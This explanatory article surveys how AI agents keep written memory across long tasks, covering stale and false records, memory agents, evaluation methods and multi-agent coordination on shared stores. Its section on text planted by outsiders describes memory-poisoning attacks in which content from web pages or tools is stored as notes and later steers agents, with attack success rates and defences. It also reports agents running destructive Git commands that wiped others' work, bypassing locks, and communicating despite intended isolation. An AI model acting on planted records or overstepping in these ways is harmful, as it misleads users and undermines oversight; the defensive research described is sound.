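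Language models make this kind of mistake even when they are given the current facts. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash received all the evidence it needed for 306 questions and got 36 wrong. Other models, acting as judges, attributed 16 of those errors to outdated information, although human judges tended to give lower figures. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent that sees old and new values together without dates or sources may average them, ask the user, or pick the old one.

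The warning sign is two active entries that disagree about the same thing. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that a fixed rule for removing replaced facts from retrieval cut such errors to almost zero. *MoM* (2026) recommends keeping the old record but marking it as replaced, so that the agent can recover it if the new one turns out to be wrong. This also preserves the history that helped the agents in *AMBER*. In the translation, the log of decisions could use the same method:

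```
decisions.md
D5. WITHDRAWN after session 8. Replaced by D11.
D11. Compile with Kotlin 2.0.
    Reason: the company changed its build server.
    Source: version check at the start of session 9.
```

The harness can leave D5 out of the context and keep it on disk.

Letting a model edit the store freely is riskier. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the five most similar stored facts whenever a new one arrives. The model also deleted facts that the new one didn't affect, and searches no longer returned any version of 13% of facts. In another system, the model GLM-4.6 added information to the memories from its training rather than from the task. A second model answered 61% of questions correctly using those memories and 83% using memories written by a smaller model.

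### Rewriting the store on a schedule

In May 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of dreaming, a scheduled form of such editing. A separate job reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions to find recurring mistakes and methods that worked. It then builds a new store without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the original intact. The developer can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first.

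Dreaming can find patterns that no single session contains. If the same date class slowed down sessions 4, 9 and 12 of the translation, a job that reads all three could turn their separate entries into one decision. Anthropic reports that in tests by Harvey, a legal software company, agents' completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming, but it gives no details of the tests.

Research on other systems suggests that merging notes can make them less useful. *Useful memories become faulty* reports that when GPT-5.4 had to merge its notes after every puzzle, it often combined notes on different kinds of puzzle into lessons that fitted none of them well. When the model could choose when to merge, it kept a separate set of notes for each of the six kinds, but only after 568 examples. Dreaming runs less often and has more sessions to compare, which may reduce this problem. It also keeps the original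 store, so a developer can compare the two versions and go back if the new one has lost something.

### A record present but not acted on

An accurate record doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this behavioral state decay in *Remember When It Matters*. An agent reads a requirement early in a task and later violates it while fixing something else, even though the text is still in its context. The clearest sign is that the agent repeats something its records list as a failure.

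Sometimes the agent recalls a record but doesn't work out what follows from it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed which tool did what during a series of tasks and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro lasting tables of what it had learned. The tables reduced exact repeated calls from 38.2 to 24.6 on average. They also contained enough information to work out which tool to try next after a change, but the model tried that tool only 12.8% of the time, hardly more than the 10.9% expected by chance.

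Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta, added a second agent whose only job is to manage memory. It runs before each step of the main agent, in two phases:

1. It reads the task, the last eight messages and its stored notes, then updates the notes. They cover stable facts, past attempts and a private summary of progress.
2. It decides whether any note should affect the main agent's next step. If so, it adds a short reminder to the context for that step. Otherwise it adds nothing.

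In one test, a customer of a simulated airline claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed him as a regular member. The main agent paid him compensation when it ran without the memory agent, but not when the memory agent reminded it to rely on verified records.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

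| Test | Main agent | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The memory agent helped in every case, but on Terminal-Bench Opus solved only two more tasks with it, which could be chance. Sonnet's larger gain may come partly from the help of a stronger model.

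Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the system with Sonnet on τ²-Bench, where the full system scored 61.2%. A version that showed the main agent every note at every step scored 58.6%, so more text was less useful than a selected reminder. But a version that gave a reminder at every step scored 61.5%, and one that gave reminders without storing any notes scored 60.8%. The evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence that the memory agent needs to choose when to give them or keep lasting notes. The memory agent also made mistakes, such as stating a guess too confidently.

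A developer can sometimes get the same benefit without a second model. In the translation, the harness could search each file for the Java date class before the agent opens it, and add F9 to the context only when the search finds a match.

### A wrong conclusion copied forward

A record can also be false from the start. Suppose the agent in session 4 searches for tests of the payment code, misspells the folder's name and finds nothing. It then writes "The payment code has no tests" in `decisions.md`. In session 5 the agent copies this into its handover note, and in session 6 it skips the tests and records this as the reason. By session 7, three records seem to support the conclusion, but all of them go back to one failed search.

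The usual sign is a confident entry with no source, or several entries with the same source. A better entry would separate the observation from the conclusion:

```
Searched tests/paymnet for payment tests in session 4.
Found none. Possible conclusion: no tests exist.
```

A later session can then see the misspelling and repeat the search.

Linking a record to its source helps only if the agent follows the link. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models that inherited records with links to their evidence but could check only a few records. One record described a restriction that a newer document had withdrawn. The models often relied on the old restriction without following the link to check it. Rules for choosing which records to check restored accurate decisions.

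In the translation, the agent should first check entries that affect many files or tell it to skip a test. An error in D2 could affect hundreds of functions, while the agent will discover a wrong file name as soon as it tries to open the file.

When the agent finds a false record, it also has to find what it did because of that record. The version history shows which files changed after the entry appeared, so the agent can test those again. Going back to an earlier commit can't undo everything, though. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent records in agents, points out that messages, payments and tickets have effects outside the store. If the agent filed a bug report because of the false record, it has to use `actions.md` to find the ticket and close it.

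### Text planted by an outsider

An outsider may be able to put a false record into the store without direct access to it, because agents read web pages, documents and messages that other people control. If an agent copies misleading text from one of these into its notes, it can mistake that text for its own conclusion in a later session. By then the source may no longer be in the context.

*MemPoison* (2026) measured this risk in ten agents. Without a defence, planted records moved their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents got 91% to 97% of tasks right without planted records, so general competence did not protect them. Text from tools or other agents was more harmful than text from the user.

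A planted record can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the memory system retrieved planted records for 90% to 95% of requests on related subjects, but for only 3% to 8% of unrelated requests. A few ordinary test questions could therefore miss the record.

An attack has to succeed twice, first when the agent stores the planted text and again when a later session acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the two stages separately. If an agent stored 40% of planted texts and later acted on half of those, the overall success rate would be 20%, so a high figure for only one stage can exaggerate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises an earlier study for using mostly idealised conditions. That study reported that agents stored the planted text in over 95% of attempts and that most attacks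 succeeded over 70% of the time.

Filters that look for harmful content are a weak defence by themselves. The earlier study found them ineffective because the planted text looked like a reasonable note about the task. *Hidden in Memory* found that success depended strongly on the harness, including how it presents documents and where it separates trusted from untrusted text. A developer can therefore reduce the risk without having to recognise every false record:

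- **Label the source.** The harness, rather than the model, marks each entry with the page, tool or person it came from, and the label stays with the entry when the agent summarises it.
- **Restrict writing.** Sessions that read outside material can save it as quoted evidence, but can't change the goal or the log of decisions.
- **Require permission.** Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need approval from a person or a fixed rule, whatever the records contain.
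- **Review and undo.** A person reviews new standing instructions, and the version history makes it possible to remove everything that came from a bad source.

In the translation, a stranger's comment on ticket 4127 could enter the store as a comment, with the stranger's name and the date, but it could not become an entry in `decisions.md` until someone at the company approved it.

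## Testing whether the records carry the task

An agent can keep accurate, well-protected records and still succeed for other reasons. The model might be able to complete the task without the records, the work already done might contain enough information to continue from, or a longer context might work just as well. A developer can test whether the records matter by keeping the model fixed and changing only what a session can read.

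### Removing the store, replacing it and restarting

Suppose the developer of the translation project saves a copy of everything after session 5, when 75 files are finished, and then starts session 6 many times from that copy under different conditions.

In one condition, the agent gets the goal and the source folder but none of the records from earlier sessions. If it translates the next files just as well, it didn't need those records for this stretch of work. The translated files are also part of the store, but they stay in place because deleting them would undo the task. The developer can remove the version history separately to find out how much the agent relies on it.

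In another condition, the agent gets the full transcript of the first five sessions instead of the records. At 12,000 tokens a file, the transcript is 900,000 tokens long. A window of one million tokens has room for that transcript, 4,000 tokens of instructions and eight more files, so the developer would compare the conditions on those eight. After session 6, the transcript would be too long for the window.

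The developer can also stop a session at a randomly chosen call and start a new one from the store. An agent has time to update its notes before a planned reset but not before a crash, so a random stop tests whether the records are good enough to resume from at any moment.

| Comparison | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Records or an empty store | Equal success | The agent doesn't need the records, or can recover the same information from the work |
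| Records or an empty store | Records do better | Later sessions depend on the records |
| Records or the full history | Full history does better | The records omit something the task needs |
| Records or the full history | Records do better | The long history distracts the model |
| Planned reset or random stop | Planned reset does better | The agent updates its records too late |

Let *S*₀ be the success rate with an empty store, *S*_R the rate with records and *S*_H the rate with the full history. The share of the history's benefit that the records preserve is:

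(*S*_R − *S*₀) / (*S*_H − *S*₀)

If an agent succeeds 30% of the time with an empty store, 70% with its records and 80% with the full history, the records preserve 0.8 of the full history's benefit. This ratio is meaningless if the full history does no better than the empty store, because the task then doesn't depend on the past.

A more direct test is to change one entry. If the developer reverses the rule for missing values (decision D2) and the new translations follow the reversed rule, the agent is acting on that entry.

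### Other explanations for a higher score

Besides gaining access to its past work, an agent given external storage usually makes more calls, spends more money, and receives prompts with instructions to plan. Writing a list of 240 files might improve the work even if no later session reads the list. To separate the effect of writing records from the effect of reading them, the developer can let the agent write its records as usual and then hide them from later sessions. The developer also needs to control for spending by giving the agent without records the same number of tokens to use on further attempts or tests.

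Chance is harder to deal with because long runs are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two success rates that average *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about this many runs in each condition:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes 396 runs of each setup. Anthropic's simplified harness took about four hours and $124 in tokens to build a music program, so a comparison on tasks of that size would cost almost $100,000. Starting many single sessions from one saved copy is much cheaper, but it misses errors that build up over a whole run.

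### Adding or emptying a store

*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers published by Anthropic, includes a small test of the first kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read four documents, about 165,000 tokens in total, on organisms used in ageing research and saved notes of about 3,000 tokens. A second session then had to compare eight organisms, including the four covered in the documents. This session ran once with the notes and once with an empty store.

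| | With notes | Empty store |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 4 | 8 |
| Calls to the model | 6 | 9 |
| Largest context, in tokens | 172,623 | 333,977 |

The agent read roughly half as much when it had the notes, but it finished the job with or without them, and He didn't score the quality of the two reports. Everything in the notes was also in the original documents, so the agent could replace what it had lost. Emptying the store would do more damage if it held a record of failed attempts, since those often aren't recorded anywhere else.

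Anthropic published better-known figures in September 2025, when it introduced its memory tool together with context editing, which deletes old tool results from the context. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that performance on a set of internal search tasks improved by 29% with context editing alone and by 39% with both features. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool raised performance by about 8% over editing alone (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08), so most of the improvement came from deleting old tool results.

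Anthropic did not report a baseline score, the number of tasks or a result for the memory tool alone. An 8% improvement could be due to chance, and the tool might add nothing for an agent that keeps its old results in context. The same announcement also reports that context editing cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test, but that figure does not measure the memory tool's effect.

### Whole harnesses against a single agent

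The largest reported gains come from comparisons that changed several things at once. In Anthropic's game-maker comparison, described earlier, the harness with a planner and an evaluator cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. For the same money, the single agent could have made 20 attempts, and one of them might have worked. The harness also ran as one continuous session with compaction, so its files mainly passed work between agents. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether records can replace a lost context.

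Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, made a closer comparison. They used the same model with and without an added layer of record keeping, which works in rounds:

1. A manager reads a record of requirements, files and facts, then defines one sub-task. It has no access to the computer itself.
2. An executor carries out the sub-task in a new context. The harness then discards the executor's transcript.
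3. An auditor inspects the result with tools that can't change it, and reports what is complete.
4. The manager updates the record, marking an item complete only if the auditor's evidence supports this.

Only the record and the audit reports carry over from one round to the next. The table shows the results with Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, where the researchers work.

| Test | Without the added layer | With it | Change in tokens |
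|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (114 tasks on screen and command line) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (108 desktop tasks) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |

The OSWorld comparison isn't a fair test of the records, because the agent with the added layer could also use the command line, while the baseline could only operate the screen. The other two comparisons used Claude Code both with and without the added layer. On Terminal-Bench, the layer raised the success rate while using fewer tokens, so greater token use can't explain that gain.

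The auditor might explain it, however. It used 38% of the tokens on Terminal-Bench and 19% on WeaveBench, and the main results include no version with the records but without the auditor. Two of the paper's examples suggest that both the records and the auditor contribute. In one, the agent without the added layer retried an unresponsive dialogue box for more than 400 steps, whereas the new system recorded the failure and collected the remaining evidence in later rounds, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92. The record probably explains that improvement. In the other, the agent had to format headings through a word processor. The agent without the layer edited the file's code directly and scored zero. The new system followed the instructions, the auditor confirmed all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89, a result that had little to do with memory.

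### Records in place of the full history

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran LongHorizon-Harness on other tests and compared it with an agent that kept its full history in the context. They also tested their own system, PoS, in which the agent acts from a structured record of the current situation and what it still has to find out and do. A checker compares each change to the record with the evidence, and another component steers the agent away from actions that no longer produce progress.

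The four tests were ALFWorld (household chores), LOCA-Bench (tasks with background text of varying length), RCA-100 (finding the causes of software failures) and ClinDiag (medical diagnosis). The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Test | Model | Full history | LongHorizon-Harness | PoS without the checker | PoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 88.8 |
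| ALFWorld | Kimi-K3 | 81.3 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-5.3 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 52.6 | 44.6 | 56.4 |
| LOCA-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 69.7 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| LOCA-Bench | GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 62.7 | 70.9 |
| RCA-100 | Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| RCA-100 | Kimi-K3 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| RCA-100 | GLM-5.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
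| ClinDiag | Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.9 | 40.6 | 44.5 | 45.0 |
| ClinDiag | Kimi-K3 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| ClinDiag | GLM-5.3 | 46.9 | 45.5 | 51.5 | 52.2 |

LongHorizon-Harness did better than the full history in nine of the 12 comparisons, but mostly by a few points. RCA-100 has 103 cases, so each is worth about a point, and the differences there amount to one or two cases. Luo and colleagues suggest that the harness suits tasks whose intermediate results an auditor can verify, and that a diagnosis consists largely of uncertain guesses.

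PoS had the highest score every time. On LOCA-Bench, the version without the checker did about as well as the full history with all three models, so the record could replace the history on that test, but the improvement came from checking the record. On RCA-100, the version without the checker scored 7 to 16 points higher than the full history. Some of that lead may come from the component that redirects a stuck agent, which this version kept.

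The main weakness of the comparison is that the two agents used very different numbers of tokens. With Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, and the agent with the full history used about 356,000. With the same number of tokens as PoS, the full-history agent could have diagnosed each case five times and chosen the most common answer.

An agent can also do much worse with a poor selection from its history than with the full history. PACE, a method that shortens older parts of the history according to how relevant they seem, scored 25 to 28 points lower on LOCA-Bench than keeping the full history.

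### The cost of building a memory

*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and energy that ten memory systems need. The systems took in five conversation histories of about 360,000 tokens each, then answered 60 questions about each one. Putting the full history into the context took about 38 seconds per question with GPT-4.1-mini. Mem0, which extracts short facts from the history in advance, needed less than a tenth of a second.

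That comparison leaves out the work of extracting the facts. The next table covers the whole process, from building the memory to answering all 300 questions, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single processor.

| System | Method | Correct answers | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword search of the original text | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 582 kJ |
| GraphRAG | Network of people, things and relations | 46.0% | 1.8 hours | 2,082 kJ |
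| A-Mem | Linked notes that the model revises | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 14,864 kJ |
| Mem0 | Short facts | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,878 kJ |
| Letta | Memory that the model manages with tools, as in MemGPT | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 15,429 kJ |

Keyword search gave the most correct answers in this comparison, while Letta used about 45 times as much energy per correct answer. Omri and colleagues caution that many of their tests reward finding exact words, and that keyword search does less well when a question uses different wording or requires several facts. The histories are also conversations, so the tests measure recall rather than task completion. Even so, the results show that a more elaborate store isn't necessarily better, and that a fair test has to count the resources used to build it.

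A restart test can also mislead if the memory system is slow to save records. When Omri and colleagues started a new session every five seconds without waiting for the memory to update, sessions using the slower systems read a store that was one or more sessions out of date. An agent might therefore do poorly after a restart because its records were saved late, even if their content was adequate.

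### What long-task tests measure

Most tests of agents on long tasks score the model and the harness together. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test built on office and design work, is meant to evaluate the harness's methods of compaction, retrying and repair along with the model.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs by misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in irrelevant behaviour. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these failures and when the context filled up, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause.

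Their finding counts against the simplest explanation, that agents fail once old text starts to drop out of the context. Bad records could still be the cause, because an agent can fail to write down an order at any point in a run. The successor, Vending-Bench 2, scores the agent's bank balance after a simulated year. That balance depends on pricing, negotiation and record keeping, so a higher balance doesn't show which of them improved.

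METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

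A time horizon can increase because the model improves, the harness improves, or both. It also measures how long tasks take people, and a task that takes a person 16 hours may still fit into one context. To isolate the effect of storage, METR would have to run the same model on the same tasks with the store emptied partway through. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's most important open measurement problems.

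### The case for records

Some developers expect written records to be enough for long tasks, and to become more useful as models improve. In principle, a record that keeps everything relevant to later decisions is as good as the full history. A person can read and correct the record, and a developer can give it to a new model as soon as that model is released. The new model should write better notes and draw better conclusions from them, without changes to the harness.

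Ma and colleagues provide some support for this view. They tested two models on the 17 WeaveBench tasks that involve computer games:

| Model | Score without the added layer | Score with it | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.680 | 0.809 | 16.5 million | 11.1 million |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0.524 | 0.733 | 10.7 million | 34.3 million |

Qwen with records scored higher than Opus without them. Opus used a third fewer tokens with the added layer, while Qwen used more than three times as many, because a weaker model needs more rounds of repair. These results fit the prediction that stronger models use records more efficiently, but they come from only 17 tasks and reflect the auditor's contribution as well as the records'.

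Records can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Ma and colleagues found smaller gains, and some losses, on tasks whose main difficulty was a single step, such as a calculation or a visual judgement. The model also has to work out what its notes imply, which Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed to do in *ScrambleToolBench*. Records are most likely to be enough when the model can already perform each step and the main risk is losing track of the overall task.

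### The case for longer contexts

Other developers expect longer contexts to make most of this machinery unnecessary. A full history keeps details that nobody expected to need, and it requires no summaries, indexes or handover notes. Anthropic's engineer argues that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. As the models improved, he removed the resets and then the division into stages, and Opus 4.6 still built coherently for more than two hours.

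Luo and colleagues' results also give this view some support. On ClinDiag with GLM-5.3, the full history did better than all four existing context-management methods they tried. In the folding experiments on Seed-OSS, the untrained model also did best with its full history in a long context.

Anthropic's changes are weaker support than they first appear. The engineer kept both compaction and the shared files, so the model didn't work from its full history alone. He first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which part had mattered, so he began removing one at a time. That method is sound, but he judged the effects on a few applications and published no success rates.

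Long contexts also still cause problems. As the background text in LOCA-Bench grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, success with the full history generally declined. PoS stayed roughly level from 96,000 tokens onwards, and at 256,000 it was 11 to 16 points ahead of the best alternative. Better results with the full history don't always mean a smaller benefit from records. On ALFWorld, PoS beat the full history by 26 points with Qwen, 13 with Kimi and 4 with GLM, but GLM already scored 93% and had little room to improve. On RCA-100, where no model was close to the maximum, it led by 15, 15 and 17 points.

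A longer context window can reduce the number of resets, and a developer may need little more than a saved transcript if the job fits comfortably inside one window. An agent still needs a way to carry information into the next context when a job outgrows the window or continues after a crash.

### The case for learning in the weights

The third view is that some skills are hard to write down, so an agent can keep them only by changing its weights. A person can't learn to ride a bicycle from a manual, however complete. An engineer who has translated 200 files may recognise code that will cause trouble before being able to explain why. Written rules might capture part of this ability, but the agent would have to reread them in every session and decide each time which ones apply, whereas a skill in the weights takes up no room in the context.

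The best evidence comes from the training experiments described earlier. MEM1 did far better than an untrained model with the same prompt and the same deletions, and ActiveMem's trained network did far better than the best retrieval system. Instructions alone evidently did not teach a model to use its notes as well as training did.

But the models in these experiments practised before the test, and their weights stayed fixed while they worked. The results show that weights can hold useful skills, including skill at keeping records, but not that an agent has to change its weights during a job. Some skills that are hard to describe in words can also go into the store as programs. For example, an agent that can't state a general rule for spotting risky date code could still save a script that tests for it.

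A direct test would make four copies of the agent after the first 200 files of the translation. One copy would get the records, another would get further training on the transcripts but no records, a third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. All four would then translate the remaining 40 files. The comparison would include the cost of the training and of writing the records. The developer would also have to try several ways of writing the records, because a skill missing from one version might still be possible to write down in a better one.

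## Several runs working from one store

When the agent in session 7 of the translation opens the handover note from session 6, the model has no memory of writing it. It would respond the same way to identical text from a different agent, because its response depends only on its weights and context. Who wrote the note affects the response only if the context names the author, and the model has no memory to check that name against. A store that links one agent's sessions can therefore link the sessions of different agents just as well.

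Those sessions can also run at the same time. At best, four agents could do the translation's 16 sessions in the time one agent needs for four. But parallel sessions can write to the store at the same moment, which causes problems that a single agent doesn't have.

### Traces and messages

Termites coordinate in this way when they rebuild a nest. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy, from the Greek words for sting and work, to explain how they do it. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes how workers drop pellets of soil that carry an attractive chemical, at first in random places. Once a heap is large enough, it attracts more workers, no matter which termites built it. They add more pellets, and a pillar forms. If there are too few termites, the chemical fades between visits and no pillar forms.

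A solitary wasp called *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and each completed stage prompts the next. In a 1978 experiment, a researcher named Smith made a hole in the funnel's neck after the third stage. The hole resembled the opening where a wasp normally begins a funnel, so the wasp built a second one on top of the first. Theraulaz and Bonabeau conclude that if a wasp can't distinguish its own work from another's, either wasp can continue the nest at any stage. Similarly, if an entry in the store wrongly lists a finished file as unfinished, an agent may translate the file again, whether or not it wrote the entry.

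In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, Heylighen (2016) states the general principle that work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or by others. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* applies this principle to people who edit a shared website such as Wikipedia.

The sender of an addressed message has to know who needs the information, whereas a trace can influence anyone who finds it later, including its author. If every pair of sixteen agents exchanges messages, they need 16 × 15/2 = 120 connections, but with a shared store they need only 16, one each. An agent that joins late can read the same records as the others. The disadvantage is that no particular agent has to read a trace or act on it. In the translation, an entry in `failed.md` is a trace, while a file containing a request for agent B to review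 file 106 is a message, even though both are in the store.

A common record can also arise without anyone planning it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in shared storage, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

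### Three large projects

Three developers have described projects in which many agents worked on one program. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a processor can run. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports experiments at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, including one in which agents wrote a web browser from scratch. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted Rust's automatic checks to prevent a type of memory error that kept causing crashes.

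| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account by | Carlini | Lin | Sumner |
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | About 64 at peak |
| Time | Two weeks | Almost a week | 11 days |
| Code | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | Over 1 million lines added |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not given | About $165,000 |
| Division of work | Agents chose their own tasks | Planners created tasks for workers | Programmed loops assigned files and errors |

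Carlini's agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, ran for nearly 2,000 sessions. The average session cost about $10 and accounted for about 50 lines of the finished compiler. Each session began in a new container with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files, much as in Anthropic's harness for a single agent. For Bun, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and about 92% of the input tokens came from the cache.

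### When two agents take the same task

Suppose 16 agents start work after session 7 of the translation. They all read the same handover note, which gives file 106 as the next one, and they all begin to translate it. Choosing at random would help less than one might expect. With 135 files left, the chance that all 16 agents choose different files is:

(1 − 1/135)(1 − 2/135) … (1 − 15/135) ≈ 0.40

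So at least two agents would choose the same file about 60% of the time, even if every file were ready to translate.

A claim is a record that reserves a task for one agent. In Carlini's harness, an agent claims a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a folder called `current_tasks` and sending this change to the shared Git repository. If another agent has updated the repository in the meantime, Git rejects the change, and the agent has to fetch the latest version before trying again. If that version already contains a claim on the same task, the agent chooses a different one. When an agent finishes, it adds its work to the repository and removes its claim.

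An agent's claim on a task has to reach the shared store before the agent starts work. If agents checked only their own copies of the store, two of them could each find the same task unclaimed and start it.

Cursor's first attempt at having agents claim tasks worked badly. The agents shared one file that listed what everyone was doing, and had to take a lock, which gave one agent at a time the right to change the file. Lin reports that agents kept locks too long, forgot to release them, or stopped working while they held one. Some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

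That figure gives a rough idea of how long the agents held the lock. If each agent holds the only lock for a share *f* of the time it spends on a task, any number of agents together can do at most 1/*f* times the work of one. If the lock was the only cause of delay, output equal to that of two or three agents would mean that each held the lock for between a third and a half of its working time. Carlini's claims cover one task each, so an agent working on one task doesn't hold up agents working on others. This may explain why he reports no similar slowdown, although he published no measurements of waiting time.

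Claims can also outlast the sessions that made them. After a crash, the new session can't remember that it holds a claim, and other agents can't tell whether anyone is still working on the task. In the translation, each claim could therefore include the run's name and an expiry time:

```
claims/106.txt
Run B, session 8. Expires at 15:00 unless renewed.
```

A new session of run B can then find its own claim by name, and another agent can take over the file after 15:00. Similarly, the termites' chemical fades unless workers keep adding to it.

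### When the work does not divide

Claiming tasks doesn't help if every agent runs into the same obstacle. At first, Carlini's agents could work on hundreds of separate failing tests. After the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. Then they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which they could only test as a whole. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

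Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that he could trust to compile the kernel correctly. His new test program did the following:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. Test whether the resulting kernel works.
3. If it works, conclude that the fault lies outside the files the new compiler handled.
4. If it fails, return some of those files to GCC and test again to narrow down the fault.

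Because the selection was random, different agents found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. If one file out of 1,024 causes a failure, an agent can find it in ten tests by halving the group each time. Some failures appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Sumner divided the work by the errors that the Rust compiler reported. An early draft of the translation produced about 16,000. The harness saved them to a file, grouped them by the part of the program they came from, and distributed them among the agents. The error list recorded the unfinished work, and nobody had to decide in advance what each agent would fix.

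### When one agent overwrites another

Bun's first full run went wrong after about two minutes. Many agents were working in the same folder, and one of them used a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another restored a set of changes, and then an agent ran a command that discards everything not yet committed. These commands are ordinary for an agent working alone, but here they affected other agents' work.

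Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner told the agents to use Git only to commit specific files, and later spread them across four copies, with 16 agents in each. He relied on the agents to follow the Git rule, but when some of Bun's tests threatened to exhaust the machine's resources, he used the operating system to limit memory and processing. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

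If the agents work on separate copies, they have to merge their changes. Git compares two versions with the last version they had in common and keeps both sets of changes where the agents edited different places. If they changed the same lines, it reports a conflict, and an agent or a person must decide what the text should be.

The translation's records would need some changes to merge well. Two agents can mark distant entries in `files.json` as done without a conflict, but every agent rewrites all of `progress.md`, so their versions would almost always conflict. Each agent should therefore keep its own handover note. It should also put its name in the label of each new decision, or two agents might both add a decision called D12.

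Another way to prevent overwriting is optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor adopted after its locks failed. Agents can read shared information freely, but the store rejects an agent's change if the information has changed since that agent last read it. Suppose agents A and B both read version 41 of the task list, and A makes a change that creates version 42. If B then submits a change based on version 41, the store rejects it, and B has to read version 42 and try again. Agents don't wait for locks, but they may have to repeat some work. Lin found this method simpler and more robust than locks.

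Carlini reports frequent merge conflicts, which Claude was able to resolve. At Cursor, hundreds of agents later worked on the same version of the browser with few conflicts. Lin's team had introduced a separate agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but found that it delayed the work more than it helped.

A merge without conflicts can still break the program. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to its old name in a different file, Git will combine the changes, but the program will fail. The agents need to test the merged version as well as their own. Late in Carlini's project, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic tests and stricter rules to keep such changes out of the shared version.

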